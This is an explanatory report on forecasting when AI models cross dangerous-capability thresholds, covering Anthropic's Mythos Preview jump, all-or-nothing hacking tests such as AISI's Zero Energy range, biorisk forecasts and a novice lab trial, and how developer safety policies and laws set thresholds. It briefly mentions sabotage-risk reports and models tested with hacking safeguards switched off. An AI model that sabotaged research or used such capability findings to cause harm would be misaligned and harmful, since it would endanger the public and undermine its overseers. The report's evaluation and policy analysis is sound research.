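The size of the jump depends partly on which date is used. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version widely since 24 February. Dated from then, the model was more than seven points above the line, though the line would also move if Anthropic dated its older models the same way. The earlier date is the relevant one for a rule that applies before internal use.

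The exact score is uncertain too, because most of Anthropic's benchmarks were too easy for the model. In May Anthropic recalculated the index with 11 benchmarks instead of 25 and got 158.3 for Mythos Preview and 154.1 for Opus 4.7. That is a gap of 4.2 points, compared with the gap of about 4.5 implied by the April figures. Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.7 therefore doesn't seem to depend on the larger set of benchmarks, though the two sets probably overlap.

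### Was it a break in the trend?

Anthropic's chart compares Mythos Preview only with other Claude models. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, converted the scores to Epoch AI's public scale to compare Mythos Preview with models from other companies. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Mythos #3* that Naam found Anthropic had gone from well behind OpenAI to slightly ahead, with no acceleration in the field as a whole. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, disputed whether the analysis was meaningful.

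Todd first treated the two charts as competing measurements and guessed that Anthropic's contained more programming and agent tasks. A reader replied that Naam's estimate came from Anthropic's scores. The estimate therefore can't confirm or refute those scores, and its accuracy depends on how well Naam converted one scale to the other.

The two findings are compatible, because a company that starts below the field's trend can rise far above its own trend just by catching up. Later results support this account. GPT-6 Astra's score on the public index in September 2026 was only about a point below Ajeya Cotra's trend of 15.5 points a year, so whatever happened at Anthropic in the spring, the best public models stayed close to the old trend.

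An average over many subjects can hide a jump in one of them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes an index of about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, on which Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend for all companies since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some people had thought the two models were equal because they looked at an early version of Mythos Preview, or at tests that both models got nearly perfect scores on. Most of the benchmarks measure the ability to exploit known software weaknesses. Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding new ones, because companies had also started spending far more on the search.

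Todd considered several explanations for how Anthropic caught up, including an unusually large increase in training compute, general skills that suddenly make long tasks possible, and AI speeding up Anthropic's own research. He thought more compute was among the most plausible, partly because Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a much larger model. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Mowshowitz also credited Mythos Preview's size, since the smaller Opus 4.7 was back on the trend line. Anthropic attributed the gains to human research but kept the details secret.

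Todd also predicted from the AECI score that Mythos Preview would have an 80% time horizon of about six hours, which would again be six months of progress in two months. In May, METR measured about three hours. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, half the predicted horizon means 3.6 months less progress, which leaves two or three months. That is roughly the normal pace, though METR's measurements at this level are imprecise.

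Anthropic's later models suggest a lasting jump in capability more than faster progress. Anthropic reported in July that Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 were both on the old trend, while Opus 5 was above it. Opus 5 scored 162.1 and the larger Mythos 5, released in June, scored 161.3, with intervals extending several points on each side. Anthropic saw no further change in the slope, but called the evidence inconclusive. In June it had described Mythos 5's AI research abilities as "on the expected trendline of improvement". Anthropic may by then have expected models to follow the higher trend.

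### Errors of level, slope and spread

A trend forecast can be wrong in three ways. The first is a level error, where the line has the right slope but is too high or too low. Pimpale and colleagues' RE-Bench forecast was probably at least partly a level error, because better use of the same models would have raised all the scores. The error for Mythos Preview looks like another, caused by a new and larger class of model. A level error stays about the same size over time, so a line that is 5.8 points too low now will be about 5.8 points too low in two years.

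If a forecast gets the slope of a trend wrong, its error grows over time. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024. If the new rate was 15.5 points a year, the old one was about 8. A forecast that extended the old trend from April 2024 would have been almost 15 points too low after two years, which is two and a half times the Mythos Preview jump. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* links the change to reasoning models, and warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

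The spread is how far individual models typically fall from the line. If a forecaster underestimates it, the probabilities for the next model can be badly wrong even if the line is accurate on average. Anthropic had only eight models on its line, which is very few for estimating how often large departures occur.

Suppose a developer expects the trend line to rise 13.6 points a year and individual models' scores to be normally distributed around it, with a standard deviation of 2 points. Its next model is due in four months, and it must have a safeguard ready if the model scores at least 8 points above the line's present level. The table shows what would happen if its forecast were wrong in each way.

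| What is really true | Expected gain in four months | Chance of at least 8 points | Expected gain in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The forecast is right | 4.5 points | 4% | 27 points |
| The level is 5.8 points higher | 10.3 points | 88% | 33 points |
| The slope is twice as steep | 9.1 points | 70% | 54 points |
| The spread is twice as wide | 4.5 points | 19% | 27 points |

A one-time jump in level matters more than a doubling of the slope for the next release, but the slope matters far more for a project that will take two years. One surprising model isn't enough to tell which of the two has changed, because either change would put it well above the trend line. The developer has to wait for later models to find out, and by then it may already be using the one that needed the safeguard.

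A trend forecast is therefore most useful to a planner for estimating roughly when a level of ability will become normal. A model as far above the trend line as Mythos Preview would reach that level about five months sooner. A safety buffer can allow for this. Its width should depend on how far models spread around the line, which can't be calculated from the line's average slope. It should also depend on whether the developer is about to train a much larger model than before, which the developer knows but most outside forecasters don't.

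## Why are dangerous-capability thresholds hard to forecast?

GPT-6 Astra scored only four points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a gain equal to about three months of progress. But on the hardest hacking test run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, Sol failed every time and Astra succeeded in every completed run. Someone who forecast the index accurately could still have been badly wrong about the hacking test. Safety policies usually set thresholds for specific abilities such as hacking.

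The test, called Zero Energy, is a simulated company network, or range, with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports tests of three OpenAI models with their safeguards against hacking switched off, so the results don't show what ordinary customers could do with them. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. AISI had spent five months building the network, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

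### Tests that count only complete success

Suppose a task has 50 steps, and a model fails if it gets any of them wrong. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, its chance of finishing is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. At 99% per step, the chance is about 60%.

| Reliability per step | Chance of finishing 50 steps | Task length at which it succeeds half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 7 steps |
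| 95% | 7.7% | 14 steps |
| 98% | 36.4% | 34 steps |
| 99% | 60.5% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 95.1% | 693 steps |

A forecaster who looked only at completed tasks would see little change as per-step reliability rose from 90% to 95%, then a sudden jump as it rose further. Small errors in forecasting reliability also become large errors in forecasting success. For example, a forecast that the next model will get between 97% and 99% of steps right is fairly precise, but it implies anything from a 22% to a 60% chance of finishing the task.

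*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) analyses the general case. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, the number of steps it can complete with probability *s* is ln(*s*) / ln(*p*). The last column of the table uses this formula with *s* at 50%. Improving accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% lets the model finish tasks ten times as long, even though the improvement looks trivial on a test of single steps.

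The formula assumes that every step is equally hard, that errors are independent, and that the model never corrects a mistake. In practice, a model's accuracy varies over a long task, and models sometimes correct themselves. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) therefore treats independent errors as a useful starting assumption, not an established law. It adds that long runs tend to go either well or badly wrong, and that researchers can't yet reliably predict what makes them go wrong.

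AISI's results on an easier network with 32 steps roughly fit this picture. In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished in ten runs, while Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished three times out of ten. If all the steps were equally hard and each run ended at the first failure, these averages would mean that reliability per step had risen from about 95.3% to 97.6%, and the chance of finishing from 21% to 46%. Both models finished less often than these estimates, perhaps because the later steps are harder, or just because ten runs are very few. The improvement looks moderate when measured by average steps but sudden when measured by finished runs.

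Other tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra also show a less abrupt change than Zero Energy does. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, reports that average success on CyScenarioBench, a set of simulated attacks, rose from 27% to 59%. On another set, success rose from 14% to 63% on the easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones, and neither model solved any in the top tier. Epoch AI had collected earlier CyScenarioBench results, which were 0% for Gemini 3 Pro, 17% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 37% for Claude Mythos 5. A forecaster could have used those scores to see progress toward the threshold before any model crossed it. But the rise from 27% to 59% is still a big gain between two models, so Zero Energy's all-or-nothing scoring exaggerated a real jump.

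A score of zero is also weak evidence about how close a model is to a capability threshold. A model that succeeds 5% of the time will fail all of its first ten attempts about 60% of the time, and a tester would need 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests using more tasks and many more attempts per task to make performance easier to predict, but says better measurement probably won't solve the whole problem.

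### The debate about emergent abilities

Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether sudden gains are real or result from how people measure them. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and said nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. In one of their examples, small models seemed incapable of a kind of arithmetic, and accuracy began to rise suddenly at about 10^22 FLOP of training compute (*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, 2026).

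In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that these jumps could be a "mirage". Many of the tests gave credit only for an exactly correct answer, which has the same effect as requiring 50 correct steps. The same models improved smoothly and predictably when a measure gave partial credit. They argued that if an ability counts as emergent because it is unpredictable, and a different measure makes it predictable, then the emergence was an illusion. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that Schaeffer and his colleagues weren't telling people to stop using all-or-nothing measures.

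*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) supports part of the reply. It re-examined four tasks that Wei and colleagues had labelled emergent. The original comparisons had sometimes used only about five models spread over a very wide range of sizes, so a smooth but steep curve could look like a jump. With more models and a general measure of capability, results from models that scored slightly better than chance were often enough to forecast where performance would rise sharply.

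Other sudden changes appear whichever measure researchers use. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested partly trained models on two sets of multiple-choice questions and measured their accuracy, the probability they gave to the right answer, and their Brier score. All three began to improve only after a model's training loss fell below a certain level.

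More recent experiments suggest that chance also affects when an ability appears. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, trained small language models of five sizes, ten times each, changing only the random starting values. On a simple task of continuing a repeated sequence, all ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned the task, but some of the smaller models never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied a lot between runs. The probability of the correct answer jumped within a short stretch of training, when the model learned which earlier parts of the text to attend to. Copying those attention patterns into a version of the model saved just before the jump gave it most of the ability early.

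Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, found that even this kind of jump can be predicted in advance. In 30 small, identically designed models, the timing of an internal component's formation almost perfectly predicted the order in which the models would gain a related copying ability. The warning typically came about 15% of the training run in advance. But when Howe designed a training language in which the component was useful for another reason, it gave a false alarm in all ten runs where the copying ability could not develop. A more elaborate signal avoided these errors. The method works only if researchers already know which internal component forms before the ability, and they would first have to find one for something as complicated as helping a novice in a laboratory.

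The "mirage" argument is of limited use for forecasting because people often find the smoother measure after the jump, which *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* warns may be hindsight bias. A developer needs to know in advance which partial scores will predict a dangerous ability. The number of completed steps is an obvious candidate for a long hacking task, but many dangerous abilities have no equally obvious measure.

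### From a test score to real harm

Even if forecasters predict a test score well, they still have to translate it into an estimate of danger. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with strong forecasting records how AI would affect the risk of an epidemic. Of the experts, 78% had doctorates and 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, according to the institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

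In a survey, the median expert gave a 0.3% chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, by accident or on purpose. The median estimate rose to 1.5% for a scenario in which AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers fixing problems in virology experiments. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

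The experts misjudged the speed of progress, and they may also have misjudged how capable AI already was. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median expert virologist on the test. By October of that year, Claude 3.5 Sonnet outscored three-quarters of the virologists.

Passing the test did not mean that a model could help novices do much more in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in summer 2025, participants worked alone on tasks that simulate parts of making a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including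 o3, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant.

The institute had asked 77 people to predict these results, and they expected AI to help far more than it did. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) gives the median forecasts.

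| | Success without AI | Success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Forecasters expected AI to pass a virology test later than it did, and they overestimated how much similar models would help people do laboratory work. No general correction, such as "expect everything sooner", would have fixed both errors. For the laboratory trial, forecasters predicted the size of the effect, so the yes-or-no form of threshold questions can't explain that error.

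Some of the gap may arise because experts write the questions in virology tests and can recognise a bad answer, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice when the model is wrong. In the trial, models often gave the wrong materials for the hardest planning task. People who used AI more did no better on the one task where Hong and colleagues could check this. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

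After o3 passed a virology test, forecasters didn't seem to expect the fivefold increase in danger that the 2025 study had suggested. Before seeing the trial results, Parry and colleagues' panel put the chance of a similar outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%, the same as the earlier study's baseline. This is only weak evidence, because the two surveys had different participants and defined an outbreak slightly differently. When 65 of the panel learned the trial results, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 didn't change them and nine raised them, and the median fell to 0.2%.

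AI may still have helped the novices in the trial. Those with AI were more likely to reach 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% range 0.74 to 2.62). Requiring people to complete three difficult tasks hid partial progress, just as counting only completed attacks does. The trial also used models much weaker than today's.

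### Wording that leaves room for judgment

Someone who correctly predicted every number in that trial would still not know whether AI had given novices "meaningfully improved assistance", the phrase in OpenAI's 2023 framework. The main result suggests it hadn't. But among people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 63% of those without, a statistically significant difference. Hong and colleagues note that researchers have no agreed definition of meaningful help for novices.

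Ambiguity of this kind limits how good a threshold forecast can be. Suppose a forecaster knows exactly what a model can do but thinks there is a 60% chance that the person resolving the question will call it "meaningful". The best possible forecast is 60%, with an expected Brier score of 0.24, almost as bad as the 0.25 from always saying 50%. That poor score would look like ignorance about AI, although it would come entirely from uncertainty about how the resolver will interpret one word.

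OpenAI's definition of "Critical" hacking ability is more detailed, but applying it still takes a lot of judgment. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". It also qualifies if it can carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. Two people could agree about everything a model had done but disagree about whether the systems were hardened enough, or whether there were enough of them to count as "many".

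Laws can have the same problem. The extra duties in the European Union's AI Act depend on whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* observes that technical experts are left to decide what this phrase means. The Act avoids some of this ambiguity by presuming that any model above a compute threshold has such capabilities.

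### The developer as judge

A company usually chooses and runs the tests for the thresholds in its own safety policy, then announces the result. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI said the model's early test results were strong enough that it could not rule out the Critical level. SecurityWeek later reported that OpenAI had classified the model as Critical, based largely on its own testing, and that this required additional safeguards before release.

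A developer needs much less evidence to say that it cannot rule out a dangerous capability than to say that the model has it. A cautious developer might rate a model as having crossed the threshold when it thinks there is a 10% chance that the model has. Someone forecasting the capability and someone forecasting the rating should then give quite different probabilities, even if they agree about the model.

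Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that the next model will have a dangerous ability. A cautious developer would announce that the threshold had been crossed 95% of the time if the model had the ability, and 40% of the time if it didn't. The chance of an announcement would be 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.4, or about 57%. If a reluctant developer would announce a crossing 60% of the time with the ability and 5% without it, the chance would be about 22%. The difference comes entirely from beliefs about the developer, because the forecaster's estimate for the model is 30% in both cases.

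Companies have reasons both to understate and to overstate how dangerous their models are. Admitting that a model is dangerous can delay its release and attract regulators, but it also advertises how powerful the model is. Some forecasters in the AI Digest survey expected OpenAI to avoid raising its risk ratings. Epoch AI thought they had overestimated OpenAI's incentive to do so, but doubted that this was the main reason they underestimated the biological rating. Sceptics said Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos Preview's hacking ability, although Epoch AI's cybersecurity index showed a real jump.

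An outside tester can reduce this uncertainty. AISI said its Zero Energy results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. But the developer still decides when to test a model and how much effort to put into getting its best performance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes that people outside the company may discover better ways of using a model after release. Customers could then gain an ability that nobody had tested for, even though there was no new model for a forecaster to predict.

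### Would precise questions solve the problem?

One reply is that these are faults of badly written questions, and that a threshold forecast works well if the question states exactly what must happen, by when, and who will check. In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute made a serious attempt to write such a question about a possible threefold acceleration in AI progress. They asked whether, in some two-year period before 2029, "effective compute" would grow by at least the same factor as it had from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

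Effective compute combines larger training runs with better algorithms. If a new model used twice the compute of the previous one, and its algorithms needed half as much compute for the same performance, effective compute would have grown fourfold. Fitting six years of growth into two is a very demanding condition. Suppose, for illustration, that effective compute had grown tenfold a year on average. It would have grown a millionfold in six years, and to do that in two, it would have to grow a thousandfold each year.

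Eight experts in AI forecasting gave a median probability of 20%, and ten superforecasters gave 8%. The medians were closer, at 20.5% and 18%, when both groups were asked to assume that AI could beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. But the groups disagreed about the consequences. For each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year, the experts' median was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. With so few people, these figures are only suggestive, and METR warned that some of the medians were fragile.

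The question is still open in December 2026, and a qualifying period could begin as late as the start of 2027. Even then, the question may be difficult to resolve, because comparing models built with different algorithms requires deciding when they have "the same performance", and no single benchmark covers such a wide range of ability. METR proposed a hypothetical expert panel to judge the models' relative economic value. Despite the careful definition, participants' explanations suggested that some had understood the terms differently. Experts generally thought such an acceleration would mean that AI had reached human-level general intelligence, while superforecasters were split. Asking for the growth factor instead of a yes or no would not have helped, because the same panel would have had to measure it.

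The reply is right about wording and about developers judging themselves. For example, the question "Will any model complete Zero Energy in at least half of ten runs by 31 December, according to AISI?" would have left little room for dispute. Question writers can also make sudden jumps less of a problem by basing the threshold on a partial score, such as the average number of steps completed.

Precise definitions help less with the problem of translating test scores into harm. The question about the Virology Capabilities Test had a clear standard, but most experts still missed the date by at least five years. Hong and colleagues specified the main outcome of the laboratory trial in advance, but the median forecast for the AI group was five times too high.

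Questions closer to real harm are also harder to test. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks in Hong and colleagues' trial, a trial of that size would have detected the effect only about 36% of the time. Researchers would need about 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2% with the usual one-sided test. They would also need to work quickly. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025, but developers had already released stronger models by the time they published the results in February 2026.

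## How do safety policies set thresholds, and where do they rely on forecasts?

Developers release new models faster than researchers can run trials like the one on novices in a laboratory, so a safety policy needs rules for acting on incomplete evidence. Most policies describe dangerous abilities in words and leave developers to judge whether a model has them. Some also require a prediction, though they don't always call it one.

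| Policy or law | What the developer measures | What it must predict | What triggers action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Test results | Test results at one-sixth of a dangerous scale | A result inside the buffer |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Test results and other evidence | Whether better use of the model could take it over the threshold | Failure to show that this is unlikely |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Abilities, behaviour and safeguards | Little about its own next model | A fixed schedule, or a much more capable model |
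| OpenAI, 2025 | Test scores, then expert review | Nothing specific | A judgement that a model is High or Critical |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Early-warning tests | Whether a model could reach the threshold before the next tests | An alert score |
| EU AI Act | Training compute | Whether a planned model will pass 10^25 FLOP | Passing that line |
| EU code of practice | Risk tiers set by the developer | When a model will pass the highest tier reached so far | Reaching a tier |
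| California and New York laws | The developer's own thresholds | Only planned compute | Compute and revenue |

### Anthropic's buffer

Anthropic's 2023 policy had the most explicit forecast. It required the company to test its models each time effective compute grew fourfold, and at least every three months. The tests were meant to give warning while a model still needed a sixfold scale-up to become dangerous.

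How much warning this gave depended on the pace of progress. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, an example used in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a sixfold increase takes just under ten months. If a model narrowly avoided the alarm in one round of tests and set it off three months later, Anthropic would have almost seven months to finish its safeguards. It needed longer than that for its next level of protection against misuse, which was still unfinished after thirteen months.

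Choosing the test score that would serve as a warning was harder. Anthropic had to know what a model with one-sixth of a dangerous model's effective compute would score, but no dangerous model existed to measure. It therefore had to forecast both how scores rise with compute and the score at which a model becomes dangerous. The first forecast is difficult, and the second is much harder, as the virology forecasts showed.

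Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024, after admitting that its techniques could not confidently predict the buffer. Its staff would instead give "informal estimates" of how further scaling and research would affect test results. The company also stopped specifying the tests in advance, and now had to argue from all the evidence that a model was far enough below each threshold. Anthropic said that fixed tests could miss new risks or be stricter than the real danger required, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one.

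Anthropic also extended the time between rounds from three months to six because the shorter interval left its teams too little time to improve the tests. It acknowledged in its first-year review that some early tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting a model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Those omissions lower a model's score and make it look further from a threshold than it is, so better tests were worth some delay. But under the old sixfold buffer and the same assumed growth, a six-month interval would have cut the shortest warning from almost seven months to less than four.

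These changes made the policy more realistic but harder to check. Outsiders could in principle have found out that a sixfold buffer was too small, but they can't score an informal estimate unless Anthropic writes it down as a number or range.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in the version in force from March 2025, still required a forecast. Anthropic had to do a full assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute or after six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and other ways of getting more out of a model. It tracked these improvements by time because it had no measure of their effect. It then had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". This is a threshold forecast, but it has no probability or deadline. Two employees could both call a crossing unlikely when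 one meant a 2% chance and the other meant 20%, and the policy gave them no way to notice the disagreement.

### Risk reports and forecasts about rivals

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The company now publishes a risk report every three to six months that covers its models' abilities and behaviour, its safeguards and its reasons for thinking that the benefits justify the remaining risk. It must also analyse any new public model that is "significantly more capable" than those already analysed. Anthropic said these reports would "quantify risk", but the policy's list of required contents doesn't include a probability of harm or a forecast of the next model's abilities.

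The rewrite also separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. This separation makes the thresholds less binding than in 2023, when Anthropic promised not to train or release models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did.

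The biological thresholds remain qualitative. In version 3.4, effective from July 2026, the lower threshold covers models able "to significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. The higher threshold covers models that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" now needed to develop new weapons of this kind.

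According to footnotes to the higher threshold, the scarce experts might number in the hundreds, the team using the model might have millions of dollars, and the weapon's effects would be at least comparable to those of COVID-19. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. These details help a forecaster picture the scenario, but there is still no measure of how well a model must replace an expert. The lower threshold has no such footnotes, so "significantly" is as open to interpretation as it was in 2025. Unlike these two, the threshold for automated AI research is defined partly by a rate of progress.

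Anthropic's firmest promise to delay its work now depends on forecasts about other companies. It applies if Anthropic has built or will "imminently" build a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will "soon" do the same. The promise doesn't set a date for either "imminently" or "soon". Anthropic can measure its own models as they train, but it has to use public releases and whatever else it can learn to estimate the chance that a competitor will cross the threshold. It concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether the conditions hold, and says it may also pause in other circumstances.

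### When a developer can't rule out a threshold

Anthropic's 2025 policy required it to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. Anthropic then had to add the stronger safeguards and check whether the model needed the next level as well. It did this in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, adding stronger protections against misuse and theft without having established that the model had crossed the biological threshold. Two months later, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT Agent as having High capability in biology, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

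A developer following such a rule might add safeguards whenever it forecasts at least a 10% chance that a model has crossed the threshold. If its forecasts are calibrated, only about one in ten of the models just above that cut-off will have the dangerous ability. The other nine don't show that the forecasts were wrong, because the rule is designed to accept false alarms to miss fewer dangerous models. Neither company has published a cut-off, so outsiders can't tell whether a precautionary decision reflects a 10% chance or a 60% chance.

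Ruling out an ability also takes more than a test that fails to find it. A developer relying only on the novice trial could not have ruled out meaningful help, because the results were compatible with AI more than doubling the chance of success on a typical task.

In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its threshold for automated AI research, but warned that ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and needed more subjective judgement than it would like. It had already promised a report on sabotage risk for each new frontier model clearly stronger than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. This is a sensible way to deal with an unclear threshold, because part of the work gets done before anyone settles whether a model has crossed it.

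### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework has two capability levels. A model is High if it could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and Critical if it could create unprecedented ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. In biology, a model is High if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating known threats than the tools available in 2021 did.

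OpenAI sets indicative scores for its automated tests in advance. It may investigate a model more thoroughly if the model reaches one of these scores. An internal group of safety leaders then weighs the evidence and recommends a rating. Although the scores are precise, the final decision is a judgement about whether the model has crossed a threshold described in words.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before release for a model that reaches its High capability threshold, and also during development for one that reaches Critical. Testing only the finished model would be too late for the Critical threshold, so OpenAI has to estimate beforehand whether the next model might reach it. In the first version of the framework, from December 2023, OpenAI promised to forecast how risks would develop so that it would have time to prepare. The thresholds in the 2025 version mostly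 describe what a model can already do.

OpenAI has sometimes published such forecasts. In June 2025 it said it expected upcoming models to reach the High level in biology, and it gave ChatGPT Agent that rating the next month. The forecast was right, but it included no probability or deadline, so it would have been hard to call wrong if the rating had come a year later.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further safeguards. In the first version, published in May 2024, the company aimed to test models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic's buffer was also sixfold, but it set a safety margin before dangerous capabilities rather than an interval between tests.

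Later versions of DeepMind's framework, including the one from September 2025, set an alert threshold for the early-warning tests. A model that reaches this threshold might reach the critical level before DeepMind runs the tests again. To set the threshold, DeepMind has to forecast the size of the capability gain that could occur between tests. If progress speeds up, it can test more often or lower the threshold. This brings DeepMind's framework closer to a working safety buffer than its competitors' frameworks, although its critical levels are just as qualitative.

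Gemini 2.5 Pro set off one of these alerts in 2025. DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached the first critical level for hacking, but that a later version might reach it within a few months. It responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold for training compute, and developers can forecast quite easily whether a model will cross it because they choose how much compute to use. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that a model will pass it. The Commission's guidelines ask providers to estimate the total before the main training run begins.

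The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets a much more demanding duty. Companies can sign the code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must define tiers of risk, based at least partly on what models can do, and estimate when they will first develop a model that exceeds the highest tier their models have already reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and draw on surveys and combined forecasts. They must also explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

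This duty combines the two kinds of forecast, because the event is the crossing of a threshold but the forecast is a distribution over dates. Threshold-weighted CRPS could score it even if models have not reached some of the tiers. Under the code, companies should also include a safety margin that allows for improvements in a model's abilities after the assessment. The main weakness is that each company writes its own tiers, so two companies' dates may refer to quite different dangers. The estimates also go to the EU's AI Office, while the public may see only a summary, so it is hard for anyone else to check their accuracy.

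American state laws require less. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or intend to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. They don't have to estimate when a model will cross a threshold, or how likely it is to do so. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires large developers to publish a safety framework, but not a forecast of this kind.

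Developers can easily predict whether a model will cross a compute threshold, but such thresholds can stop tracking the abilities that matter. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that Anthropic disclosed training most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some at the frontier, with less than 10^26 FLOP. Those models would fall below California's threshold, although the company would still be covered if it had trained even one model above it. Outsiders had estimated much higher training compute, so counts of models above a legal threshold may be unreliable even when the forecasting method is sound.

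### A limit based on predicting text

In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on a different continuous measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare models by perplexity. Its logarithm, log-perplexity, is another name for pretraining loss. It is the model's average log score over the *N* tokens (words or parts of words) in a test text, where *q*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to token *i*:

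log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) Σ ln(*q*ᵢ).

If OpenAI's figures use natural logarithms, a log-perplexity of 0.9 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 41%, and 0.7 means about 50%.

This is one of the easiest quantities for a developer to forecast, because small training runs predict the loss of a large one closely. The developer can also choose a smaller run if the planned one would go over the limit. It can predict much less accurately what a model with that loss will be able to do. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7 but doesn't know what they will be, according to a passage reproduced in Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) includes a comment from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer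 on the dangers of AI: "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where" on the scale.

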